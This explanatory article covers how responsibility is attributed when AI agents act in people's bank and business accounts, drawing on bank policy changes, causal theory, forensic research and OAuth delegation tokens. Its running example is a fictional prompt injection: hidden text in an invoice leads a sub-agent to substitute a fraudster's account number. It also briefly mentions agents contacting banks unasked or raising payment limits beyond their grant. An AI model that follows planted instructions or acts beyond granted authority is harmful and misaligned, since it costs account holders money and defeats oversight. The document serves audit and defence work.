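# Trust scoring and the attribution of actions between people and the AI agents that act for them

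## People, agents and the accounts they share

In the auditing of AI agents, attribution means determining which party is responsible for an action that software took on someone's behalf. Trust scoring means giving each party a number for how far others can rely on it, and updating that number as evidence about the party's conduct comes in. People now let software act inside bank accounts, mailboxes and purchasing systems registered only in their own names. When one of these actions does harm, the account holder, the software, a second piece of software and an outside fraudster may each have contributed, but the records list only one of them.

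An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through tools. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chat window. A chat assistant only returns text, but an agent's developers also connect the model to tools that can, for example, open a web page, read a mailbox or submit a payment. The model receives a task in ordinary language and produces a request to use one of these tools. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. This repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. The person who hands over the task specifies the aim and leaves most of the steps open.

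Meta's assistant Muse, for example, helps consumers analyse their spending by connecting to services such as Plaid, which passes financial data between banks and apps, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Many users give Plaid their bank login or give it access through the bank's own portal.

### Principals, delegation and impersonation

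Security engineers use the word *principal* for any party that has its own identity in a system and can hold authority there. A person, an organisation, an automated service or an AI agent can be a principal. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for the party on whose behalf an agent acts. In the engineers' sense, whether an agent is a principal depends on the system. For example, a company may register an agent in its own network while the company's bank has no record of the agent.

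A principal can let an agent act in two ways. *Delegation* gives the agent limited authority and keeps both identities visible, as when an assistant signs a letter on behalf of a director and both names appear on it. In *impersonation*, the agent uses the principal's own credentials, typically a username and password, and the receiving system registers only the principal. An everyday equivalent is lending a colleague your bank card and PIN. Impersonation in this sense does not imply fraud, since the principal may have shared the password willingly.

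Agents can also pass work to one another. An *orchestrator* is an agent that hands out parts of a task to other agents, called *sub-agents*. The *delegation chain* is the ordered list of parties, from the one that first granted authority to the one that carried out the action.

A system's *audit log* records who did what and when. It normally identifies the "who" by the credential that opened the session, so it can record the credential correctly without showing which party used it. Even a log that names every party to the session may omit an outsider whose text changed what the agent did. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in an e-mail, web page or document that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were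 an instruction.

A *trust score* is a number that represents how far others can rely on a party. An audit system updates it based on the party's observed behaviour. For instance, if an agent leaks data, its score might fall, and its owner might then require a person to approve more of its actions.

### The invoice example

In this fictional case, Dana, an accounts clerk, pays her employer's suppliers through the bank's website. She has given her agent, Ledger, her username and password, and she tells it to pay the week's invoices. Ledger, an orchestrator, sends the invoices to a sub-agent, Reader, which extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each. One invoice includes an instruction to pay into a new bank account, in text that a person glancing at the page would not notice. Reader follows the instruction and returns the new account number along with the genuine ones. Ledger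 assembles a batch of 40 payments, Dana approves it with one click, and €8,400 goes to a stranger. The bank's log lists only Dana's name against the payment.

The entry is accurate, since Dana's password opened the session and her click released the money. But the same entry would appear if Dana had mistyped the account number, if she had stolen the money herself, or if Ledger had mixed up two suppliers without any help from an outsider. An auditor who has only the bank's log cannot tell these cases apart. Ledger and Reader may have kept records that would show what happened, but the bank does not hold them.

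Dana's part is also less clear than the word "approved" suggests. She authorised Ledger to prepare payments and released this one, but she did not mean to pay a stranger. One click released 40 payments together, which is weak evidence that she considered each of them.

### Agents inside American bank accounts

Large US banks faced the same problem in autumn 2026, though no theft of this kind was known. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 22 October, cited unnamed sources who said that major banks were detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts. Customers had usually given the agents permission and a login, although most banks' rules require a human to log in. Some agents had contacted call centres or had appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Many banks could not tell whether the customer had wanted a given action. One executive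 told Mills that their bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to distinguish an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had got into the account by itself.

There is less evidence of agents acting independently than of passwords being shared. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that the agents were largely following their users' instructions and were not draining accounts. The example of an unapproved act was an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, though it said that two people familiar with the matter had confirmed the banks' restrictions to Reuters. Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents, but its spokesperson said that the bank had seen no rogue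 agents on its platforms. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, receives a daily count of blocked agents and described the number as "not many", according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*.

A count of blocked agents cannot include those that passed unnoticed, and there is good reason to expect some. According to National Law Review's legal update *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, an agent that logs in with the customer's password has the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. The update somewhat overstates the difficulty in calling such an agent indistinguishable from the customer, since Schwab blocks agents every week and a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot this kind of activity. But the login itself does not reveal the agent, so the bank must infer its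 presence from other signs. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports a related point from panellists at an industry conference, who said that banks built their identity checks for humans and had not planned for software that arrives with a customer's genuine credentials.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, so their warnings should be read with some caution. An agent could move a household's balance from a checking account paying roughly 0.1 percent to alternatives yielding 3.3 to 5 percent. The National Law Review update mentions one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

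David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected to the alarm. He wrote on X that agents with a user's authorisation are very different from rogue agents that could amount to cyberattacks, and that most of the activity in the Axios report involved authorised agents. His distinction between kinds of access is sound, and the banking source similarly told Reuters that activity is not automatically unauthorised when the account holder shared the login voluntarily. However, IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that giving an agent access to an account differs from approving everything it does afterwards. Ledger had Dana's permission to be in the account, but she did not want it to pay the stranger. An honest customer's authorised agent that follows a fraudster's instructions while handling one invoice does not clearly fit either of Sacks's groups.

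### What the banks did

Some banks tried to block agents at the login page, some wrote contracts that make customers responsible for whatever their agents do, and a few did both. Most still allowed *read-only* access, which lets software view balances and transactions but not move money. This access often runs through "open banking" providers, which let customers share account data through a channel the bank accepts. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank changed its terms in November to make customers responsible for their agents' actions, and that Citizens and PNC followed.

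| Institution | Response | What it still allows or plans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars outside agents from acting in customer accounts (13 October). Terms effective 1 January 2027 treat a customer who gives an agent access as authorising everything it does. | Read-only data through open banking providers | National Law Review |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents that try to move client money, 10 to 20 times a week (16 October) | Plans connections that show balances and move no money | National Law Review, IBTimes UK |
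| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or transacting (16 October); holds customers responsible for agents they let in (November) | Limited read-only access through certain providers | National Law Review, TechRadar |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block. Terms effective 24 November put the risk on the customer. | Agent access at the customer's risk, which the bank may end | National Law Review |
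| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents from its platforms | Not reported | Mills |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits and is working out who would be liable for their payments | Wants a human to authorise outgoing money | IBTimes UK |

Wells Fargo's summary of its terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from them. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make the customer responsible even when an agent exceeds the authority the customer gave it. Such clauses determine who bears a loss under the contract, but they do not help an auditor establish what happened. The result would be the same whether Dana had stolen the €8,400 or a stranger had steered Reader. The contract may not settle who bears the loss either, since Black Enterprise's *Major Banks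 Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) cautions that such terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law.

Banks already have a better arrangement for people. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version), an account owner can appoint a human delegate, who enrols with a separate username and password. The owder can restrict some delegates to viewing. The agreement is as strict as the new AI clauses, because it treats a delegate's transactions as authorised by the owner even if the owner did not want them. But a separate login lets the bank tell the delegate's session from the owner's and end the delegate's access without ending the owner's. When Ledger uses Dana's password, the login does not distinguish its session from hers, and the bank can lock Ledger out at the login page only by changing or suspending Dana's password.

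Several companies have begun to move agents in the same direction. JPMorgan Chase's terms require agents that use its systems to identify themselves as agents, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would signal to a company that a personal agent is acting for a customer. Robinhood, a brokerage, offers agent accounts that are separate from the customer's other money, with spending limits and an off switch for the agent. A label shows that an agent was present, and credentials that name both the person and the agent can record more. Neither would have exposed the text in Dana's invoice, because Ledger would have submitted the same batch under its own name.

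Dana's employer, looking into the missing €8,400, must therefore decide whether the payment was Dana's action, Ledger's, Reader's or that of the person who planted the text, and how the answer should change what each of them is trusted to do. If the employer goes by the bank's log, it will supervise Dana more closely and leave Reader to process next week's invoices as before. If it blames only the fraudster, it will have no reason to ask whether one click should release 40 payments.

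## What it means to attribute an action

To attribute an action to a party is to conclude from evidence that the party has a particular relation to it. The question "whose payment was it?" could refer to any of at least five relations. A party may have executed the action, supplied the authority for it, directed its content or caused it, or may have to answer for it. In Dana's case, different people and programs hold these relations, so her employer learns very little from a report that the payment "was Dana's".

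The auditor also has to say which action the finding is about. Four actions led to the loss of the €8,400: Reader extracted an account number, Ledger added it to a batch and submitted the batch, Dana released the batch, and the bank moved the money.

### Five relations

A party *executed* an action if it issued the request that a system then carried out. The evidence is a record of the request, matched to its result, with something that identifies the sender. Ledger executed the submission of the batch and Dana executed its release. The bank's log shows the same login for both actions, so the auditor needs Ledger's records to tell who executed each one.

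An action used a party's *authority* if the receiving system accepted it because of a permission that party held. The evidence is the credential and the grant behind it. The payment used Dana's authority, which her employer had given her. Whether the action stayed within the grant is a separate finding. Dana let Ledger prepare payments to suppliers, so a payment to a stranger fell outside the grant, even though the bank's system accepted it.

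A party *directed* an action's content if its choice determined the relevant feature, such as the payee. Several parties can direct one payment. Dana chose to pay the week's invoices, the supplier set the amount, and the fraudster chose the account. To establish who directed what, the auditor traces each value to its source, but ordinary logs often do not make this possible. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a flat log may show that an agent opened a web page and later used an e-mail tool, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's reasoning.

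Even a known source does not settle who directed an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool. The tool's output affects the payment, but the user still chose Alice. If text in that output redirects the money to Mallory, the user did not choose the recipient.

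Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases to test whether a score of outside influence, like those used by some guardrails, could tell these situations apart. They moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool's answer and kept the permission and the action the same. The score moved towards the attack range in all 24 cases with both models tested. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did. The unauthorised actions still looked more suspicious overall, so the score is somewhat informative about attacks, but its size does not show whether the user authorised the action.

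*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, offers a practical test of who directed an agent's action. It labels a tool call "observation-driven" if the call needed more influence from untrusted material than the user's task warrants, and "intent-supported" otherwise. When Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on their matched cases, it blocked 47.1 percent of the authorised actions and 36.3 percent of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were few and artificial, but the result is a reason not to treat its labels as proof of who directed an action.

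The method in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) succeeded in an easier case. A user asked an agent to read an e-mail that contained an instruction to send address data to an outsider, and the method identified the e-mail's body as the decisive input. That user had never asked the agent to send anything. Dana did ask for payments, and all 40 account numbers came from invoices, where suppliers normally put them. The log would look much the same if a supplier had really changed banks, so phoning the supplier would be a better way to check than reading the log more closely.

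A party *caused* an outcome if its conduct made the right kind of difference to that outcome, which the auditor judges by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. A party must *answer* for an action if a rule in force obliges it to explain the action, correct it or bear the loss. The auditor looks for such rules mainly in contracts, company policy and law. A manager may have to answer for a payment that she neither made nor knew about. In the invoice example, the employer's payment policy would determine whether Dana, her manager or the team that runs Ledger answers to the company. Legal liability to outsiders is a separate question.

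Execution and causation are easy to confuse. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causality to the executor when both parties were human or both were AI. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), recent work on delegation deals with who may act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains a largely open problem.

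### Four causes of one payment

Under the *but-for test*, which courts widely use, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Take the harm to be that €8,400 reached the stranger. Four factors pass:

- Without the hidden text, Reader would have returned the supplier's real account number.
- Without Dana's request, Ledger would have prepared no payments that week.
- If Ledger had compared the new account number with earlier payments and stopped, the payment would not have been in the batch.
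- If Dana had withheld her approval, the money would have stayed where it was.

Causation alone therefore does not pick out one party. The result also depends on how the auditor describes the harm. If the employer owed the supplier €8,400, that sum would have left the account anyway, so the hidden text is a but-for cause of where the money went but not of its leaving the account.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more exact account of *actual causation*, meaning the causes of one particular event. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains how it represents a situation as variables linked by equations. For the invoice, let T, R, L and A stand for the hidden text, Dana's request, Ledger's compliance and Dana's approval. Each is 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, and P is 1 if the stranger receives the money. Then

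P = min(T, R, L, A)

so P is 1 only when all four are 1, and changing any one of them to 0 prevents the payment. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proves that any single factor that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition. All four factors remain causes.

The account helps where the but-for test finds no cause. Suppose the fraudster had hidden the same instruction in both the invoice and the covering e-mail, and either was enough to mislead Reader. Removing only one would not change the outcome, so neither would pass the but-for test. The definition in Halpern's 2014 paper lets the auditor test each text as if the other were absent, so both count as causes.

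Now suppose that Reader took the account number from the e-mail and never reached the hidden text in the invoice. Only the e-mail misled it, but without the e-mail the invoice would have done so. Under the 2015 definition, a factor is a cause if it meets three conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- The outcome disappears when one changes the factor and holds some set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were.
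- The factor contains nothing superfluous.

The auditor can hold fixed the fact that Reader never reached the invoice's hidden text. Under that condition, the wrong payment would not have happened without the e-mail's text, so that text is a cause. The invoice's text fails the same test because the payment would have happened without it.

Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a *degree of responsibility* for each factor, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. In Halpern's example of an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote for the winner becomes decisive, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. The two duplicate texts would each have a degree of 1/2. In the original invoice example, k is 0 for all four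 factors, so each has a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares of a total, and Dana's is the same as the fraudster's.

Dana and the fraudster differ in what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a party could expect, given what it knew or should have known. In Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which one. That marksman caused the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The fraudster knew what the hidden text was for. If Dana could reasonably put the chance of a misdirected payment in the batch at one in a thousand, her degree of blame for approving it would be about 0.001. A warning on her screen would have raised her degree of blame sharply.

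The law sometimes goes further and stops treating an earlier careless act as a cause once someone else deliberately exploits it. If Anne negligently spills petrol, her spill is a cause of the fire when Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, but not when he throws the cigarette maliciously. Halpern reproduces such judgements by ranking situations from more to less normal, which would favour treating the fraudster's text as the cause and Dana's click as background. But he concedes that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking. An auditor who relies on normality should therefore state the norm, such as a written company rule that staff confirm every changed account number by phone.

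### Rerunning the agent

The four but-for answers are assumptions about what Reader, Ledger and Dana would have done. An auditor can sometimes check the assumptions about software. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a claim about why an agent failed should come with an experiment. The investigator restores a saved state of the agent, changes only the part of its history that is said to have caused the failure, and lets it continue. For the invoice, this means running Reader again without the hidden text. A transcript shows that the text came before the wrong account number, but not whether Reader would have returned that number anyway.

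A saved state can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which a fixed program replaced the language model. They restored several copies of each state and gave every copy the same starting value for the random-number generator that decided when tools failed. These copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time. Without a shared starting value, copies of the same state disagreed with one another in 17 and 22 states, respectively. The snapshots had omitted the generator's position in the original run, and once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original. An auditor who had compared only copies with the same starting value would have trusted a faulty reconstruction. Pakhomov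 and Nijkamp did not measure how much such faults matter when a real model makes the choices.

Other researchers have built tools for this kind of test. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model repeat one step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version and reruns everything after it. It counts the step as responsible if at least one of several corrections turns failure into success. Correcting either Reader's step or Ledger's would have saved the €8,400, so this method could count both steps as responsible.

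Two reasonable rules can also select different steps. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) simulated a short chain in which one step retrieves a value and a later step usually follows it. Shah's rule, which selects the point at which the outcome became settled, chose the later step in all 60 runs. A rule that selects the step whose own choice made the largest difference chose the retrieval step in 52. In the invoice example, the first rule would tend to select the submission or release of the batch, and the second Reader's extraction. An auditor therefore has to report which rule produced the finding.

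A step may have contributed to the result even if its measured effect is zero. In about one run in ten of Mahale's chain, the retrieval step influenced the result, but its direct and indirect effects cancelled exactly. The measured effect is also zero when a step makes the same choice every time it is rerun. If Ledger copies every account number that Reader returns, rerunning Ledger's step produces the same batch each time and doesn't show whether a check by Ledger would have prevented the loss.

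### Hard cases

The following variations on Dana's work show how one relation can hold without another. The table omits causation because in nearly every row both Dana and Ledger did something that passes the but-for test. The last column is based on an assumed company policy under which staff answer for what they instruct or approve, and the team that runs Ledger answers for anything else Ledger does.

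| Case | Executed by | Authority used | Content directed by | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instruction: "Pay €500 to this account today" | Ledger | Dana's | Dana | Dana |
| Vague instruction: "Deal with the overdue bills" | Ledger | Dana's, with unclear limits | Dana (the aim), Ledger (which bills) | Dana, or Ledger's team if Ledger's reading was unreasonable |
| Outside the granted scope: Ledger raises a payment limit unasked | Ledger | Dana's login, beyond her grant | Ledger, unless planted text steered it | Ledger's team |
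| Scheduled job that Dana set up months ago | Ledger | Dana's, if the grant still stands | Dana, at set-up | Dana |
| Approval given unread | Ledger (submission), Dana (release) | Dana's | Whoever chose the details | Dana, for approving |
| Dana takes over mid-session, corrects the amount and submits | Dana | Dana's | Ledger (payee), Dana (amount) | Dana |
| Sub-agent that Dana never knew of | The sub-agent | Dana's, passed on by Ledger | Dana (the aim), Ledger (the subtask) | Ledger's team |

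The takeover is easy to classify once the auditor knows when Dana took control, but a shared login may hold no record of that moment. To attribute the unknown sub-agent's action, the auditor needs a record that connects it to Ledger's action, and Ledger's action to Dana's request. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) calls a failure of attribution across agents "attribution dilution" and proposes tree-shaped records to prevent it.

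### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined how much of this evidence a working assistant leaves behind. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and copied the disk after each one. By comparing successive copies and reading the program's code, they worked out which files each kind of action creates or changes.

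They then propose placing each of the agent's actions in one of four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent itself, or indeterminate. An investigator would draw on several kinds of file:

- Session transcripts hold the user's messages, any reasoning that the model's provider disclosed, and each tool call with its result.
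- Configuration files and their backups show which model the agent used and what it had permission to do.
- Memory files show some of what the agent had stored about the user and earlier work.
- Schedules and their run histories reveal actions that no user message immediately preceded.
- Records of sub-agents show which tasks the main agent passed on, though OpenClaw may delete some of them within about an hour.

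An investigator who reads these files carelessly can attribute an action to the wrong party. When the main agent gives a sub-agent a task, the sub-agent's transcript labels the task as coming from the "user", although no person wrote it. The investigator has to follow the link back to the parent session. By contrast, a scheduled action has no user message just before it, but the user may have requested the schedule months earlier.

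The four classes describe how far the agent acted on its own, but they do not clearly cover actions prompted by an outsider. Dana did not instruct the payment to the stranger, her request was not ambiguous about whom to pay, and Ledger did not initiate the payment unprompted. An investigator using only these classes would have to call the payment indeterminate, even after finding the hidden text. Such cases need a separate finding about who directed the content. Gruber and Hilgert also do not report testing whether different investigators would classify the same action the same way.

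Some gaps in the record would remain even if every file were intact. OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text that the model received before each decision, and its memory and settings may have changed since the incident. Some providers return only summaries of the model's reasoning, and these can omit what influenced the choice.

The agent's behaviour also varies between runs. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could lead OpenClaw to create a scheduled job or to edit a file of periodic tasks. They give three reasons: the model selects its output partly at random, the text assembled for it differs from run to run, and outside services return different answers at different times. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so an investigator can rely on them more than on a single replay. But even a complete reconstruction of the inputs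 would not guarantee a unique explanation of what the agent did. Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and they did not examine the computer's memory or network traffic.

### Revising a finding as evidence arrives

*Dynamic attribution* means attributing each action separately and revising the finding when new evidence arrives. The alternative is to attribute all actions in advance by a rule such as "always the account holder", as the new bank terms do. Such a rule is predictable and easy to apply. It can establish who must answer for an action, but not who executed, directed or caused it.

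Suppose the employer starts with the bank's log. It shows that the payment used Dana's authority, because the session was opened with her password, but it doesn't show who executed the payment or who directed it. If the employer suspended Dana at this stage, it would be treating a finding about authority as a finding about intent.

The employer then obtains the agents' transcripts and the original invoice, and finds the hidden text. The supplier confirms that it never changed banks. The auditor can now find that Ledger submitted the batch and that whoever planted the text directed the payment to the new account. Theft by Dana becomes much less likely, but she could have planted the text herself, so the auditor would need to trace where the invoice came from to rule that out. The finding about authority stays the same, and Dana's request and approval are still but-for causes.

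The approval record, found later, shows that the screen listed 40 supplier names and amounts, without account numbers, and that Dana clicked after 12 seconds. She almost certainly did not check each payment, but a careful check of that screen would not have revealed the change. The auditor therefore judges her lack of care less harshly and has reason to examine whoever designed the screen. If the record had shown a new-account warning beside the payment, the same click would have counted heavily against her.

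The approval record might also be missing. Nian and colleagues classify an action's compliance with a rule as compliant, in violation, or undecidable from the record. They show that one missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains. If the employer required a person to see a changed account number before approving it, and no one recorded what the screen displayed, the auditor should mark Dana's approval as undecidable.

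## Credentials and logs that name both the person and the agent

The auditor in Dana's case had to combine the bank's log, the agents' transcripts, the invoice and the approval record, because the bank had registered only Dana's password. Systems that record each delegation when it happens would remove much of this work. These systems need a credential that identifies both Dana and Ledger, and a log that links each action to the one that led to it.

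### A token with two names

Many websites let people connect an app to their account without giving the app their password. They usually do this with OAuth, in which an *authorisation server* issues the app a *token*, a short piece of data that the app presents with each request. The server typically signs the token so that the receiving service can detect any change to it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how to exchange one token for another. The new token can identify two parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, approved the method as a Proposed Standard.

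Suppose Dana's employer runs an authorisation server and the bank accepts its tokens. Ledger would then get access in four steps:

1. Dana logs in and receives a token that identifies her. An optional entry, `may_act`, can name Ledger as a party that may act for her.
2. Ledger sends the server Dana's token and a token of its own, and states which service it wants to use and for what.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether Ledger may act for Dana.
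4. The server issues a new token that identifies both of them, and Ledger presents it to the bank.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "exp": 1790003600,
  "scope": "payments.prepare",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "ledger" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` is the service the token is meant for, `exp` is its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and `scope` is what the token permits. The subject (`sub`) is Dana and the actor (`act`) is Ledger. A bank that logs both can distinguish batches submitted by Ledger from those Dana entered herself.

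If Ledger sends only Dana's token in step 2, the server cannot issue a delegation token. It can still issue an impersonation token, which is safer than a shared password because the server can limit it to certain tasks, a short period or a single use. But like the password, it identifies only Dana, which is a flaw for an auditor.

Even a delegation token shows only which agent the server issued it for, not who is using it. The tokens in Jones and colleagues' examples are *bearer* tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. A thief who copied Ledger's token would appear in the bank's log as Ledger. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose tying each agent's credential to a key that the agent generates and keeps, so that a copied credential is useless without the key.

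### Adding Reader to the chain

Reader needs to open the employer's invoice archive. Ledger passes it a token when it hands over the task, and Reader exchanges that token for one that the archive will accept:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://invoices.employer.example",
  "exp": 1790000300,
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reader",
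    "act": { "sub": "ledger" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, Reader, makes the request. Each earlier actor is nested one level deeper, so an auditor can read the delegation chain as Dana, Ledger, Reader.

Jones and colleagues allow the archive to consider only the token's top-level entries and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the archive can log Ledger's name for a later audit. But using the nested entry to refuse Reader's request would violate the standard, even if the archive's operator distrusts Ledger.

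The nested entries may also be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain through several exchanges. A token that names two agents does not prove that only two took part. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on related IETF work, asked for guidance on chains in which one party uses a cookie or an ordinary API key (a password for software) instead of OAuth. If Ledger logs in to a service with Dana's password, the chain there does not name Ledger.

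A more basic problem in the invoice example is that Reader would not appear in the bank's token even if every server did its job. Reader picked up the false account number from an invoice and returned it to Ledger as text, and Ledger submitted the payment under its own name. The bank's chain, Dana and then Ledger, would be complete and correct, because the nested entries trace how permission passed from one party to the next. They don't record where the account number came from.

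### How authority should shrink

Ledger needs permission to prepare payments, while Reader only needs permission to read invoices. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting what a token permits and how long it lasts, but they leave the limits to each deployment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, lists narrowing permissions as an unsolved problem because there is no clear mechanism for doing it as agents create sub-agents.

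Besanson's SARC, a design that builds a company's rules into the software running its agents, has a simple rule for this. A party may use a permission only if it and every party before it in the chain hold that permission. If A₀ is Dana's set of permissions, A₁ Ledger's and A₂ Reader's, then the authority of the party at position k is

auth(k) = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ A(k)

where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. Suppose Dana may read invoices, prepare payments and release them. Ledger's own permissions are to read invoices, prepare payments and edit supplier records. When Ledger acts for Dana, it can read invoices and prepare payments, but it can neither release a payment nor edit a supplier record. If Reader's own permissions cover invoices and contracts, it can read only invoices when it acts for Dana. Adding another agent can never add a permission, and if none remains, the workflow stops.

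The rule works only if the tools apply it. If Reader logs in to the supplier database with its own account and the database checks only that account's permissions, Reader could change a record that Dana has no right to change. Besanson therefore requires tools to check the combined authority of the whole chain.

Some actions need more than one person's permission, such as a large payment that both Dana and her manager must release. By default, Besanson requires everyone concerned to agree. A company that wants permission from any one of them to be enough has to specify this in advance.

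A company's rules should also stay in force when one agent passes a task to another. Otherwise an agent could get round a rule, deliberately or not, by handing the work to a sub-agent that never received the rule. If staff must confirm every changed account number by phone, for example, Reader cannot apply the rule because it has no record of earlier payments. Besanson would assign the check to the party closest to the action that has the necessary information, which here would be Ledger.

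Withdrawing a permission is harder than granting one. Jones and colleagues' standard does not tightly link a new token to the one used to obtain it. If Dana cancelled Ledger's token, the token that Reader had obtained with it might keep working until it expired, unless the deployment passed the cancellation on. This is a good reason to make a sub-agent's token expire within minutes.

Ledger's narrower authority, as currently defined, would not have stopped the €8,400 payment, because `payments.prepare` lets it prepare payments to any payee. The bank could have rejected the payment if the permission had covered only account numbers on an approved list.

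### A record for each action

Besanson attaches six items, which he calls an attribution tuple, to every entry in an agent system's log. The table lists them for two of the actions behind the €8,400. The company rules in the last row are invented.

| Item | Reader reads the invoice | Ledger submits the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Call chain | Dana, Ledger, Reader | Dana, Ledger |
| Planner (chose the action) | Reader | Ledger |
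| Executor (called the tool) | Reader | Ledger |
| Tool | Invoice archive | Bank payments |
| Combined authority | Read invoices | Prepare payments |
| Rules checked, with results | Invoice arrived through the usual mailbox: passed | Batch total below the limit: passed. Supplier names on the approved list: passed |

The planner and the executor would be different agents if one selected the payments and another submitted them. The record omits Dana's release of the batch because it was not an agent's tool call, so the employer needs to record it separately.

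The last row is the most useful to Dana's employer. It lists only the rules that the software checked, and none of them compares the account number with earlier payments. The bank's log could not have shown this gap in Ledger's design.

Besanson also requires the orchestrator to keep each sub-agent's entries in full, attached to the hand-off that produced them. If Ledger replaced Reader's entries with a summary such as "40 account numbers extracted", the auditor would lose the record of Reader's part in the payment.

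None of the six items shows where the account number came from. SARC handles this separately by tagging content from outside the organisation with its source, so that a rule can hold back an important action that relies on untrusted content. All 40 account numbers in Dana's batch came from suppliers' invoices, so they would all have had the same tag. The auditor could have used the tag to trace the numbers to the invoices, but not to tell which invoice was false.

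Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, where it allowed no violations of its strictest rules as long as the software expressed those rules exactly. The simulation is evidence that such a system can enforce rules, but it did not test whether auditors attribute actions more accurately when they have the tuple.

### Logs that reveal tampering

After the loss, the team that runs Ledger might be tempted to delete an embarrassing entry from its log. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against such deletion on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed.

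An append-only log does not let anyone delete or reorder entries, but its entries are not mathematically linked, so its protection depends on the software and the people who administer it.

A hash-chained log adds that link. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The hash of each entry covers both the entry itself and the hash before it:

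h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

If someone alters entry 17, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 18. But a person who controls the whole log can alter entry 17 and recompute every later hash, or cut entries off the end and leave a shorter, still valid chain. An auditor can detect either change by comparing the log with a hash that someone else stored earlier.

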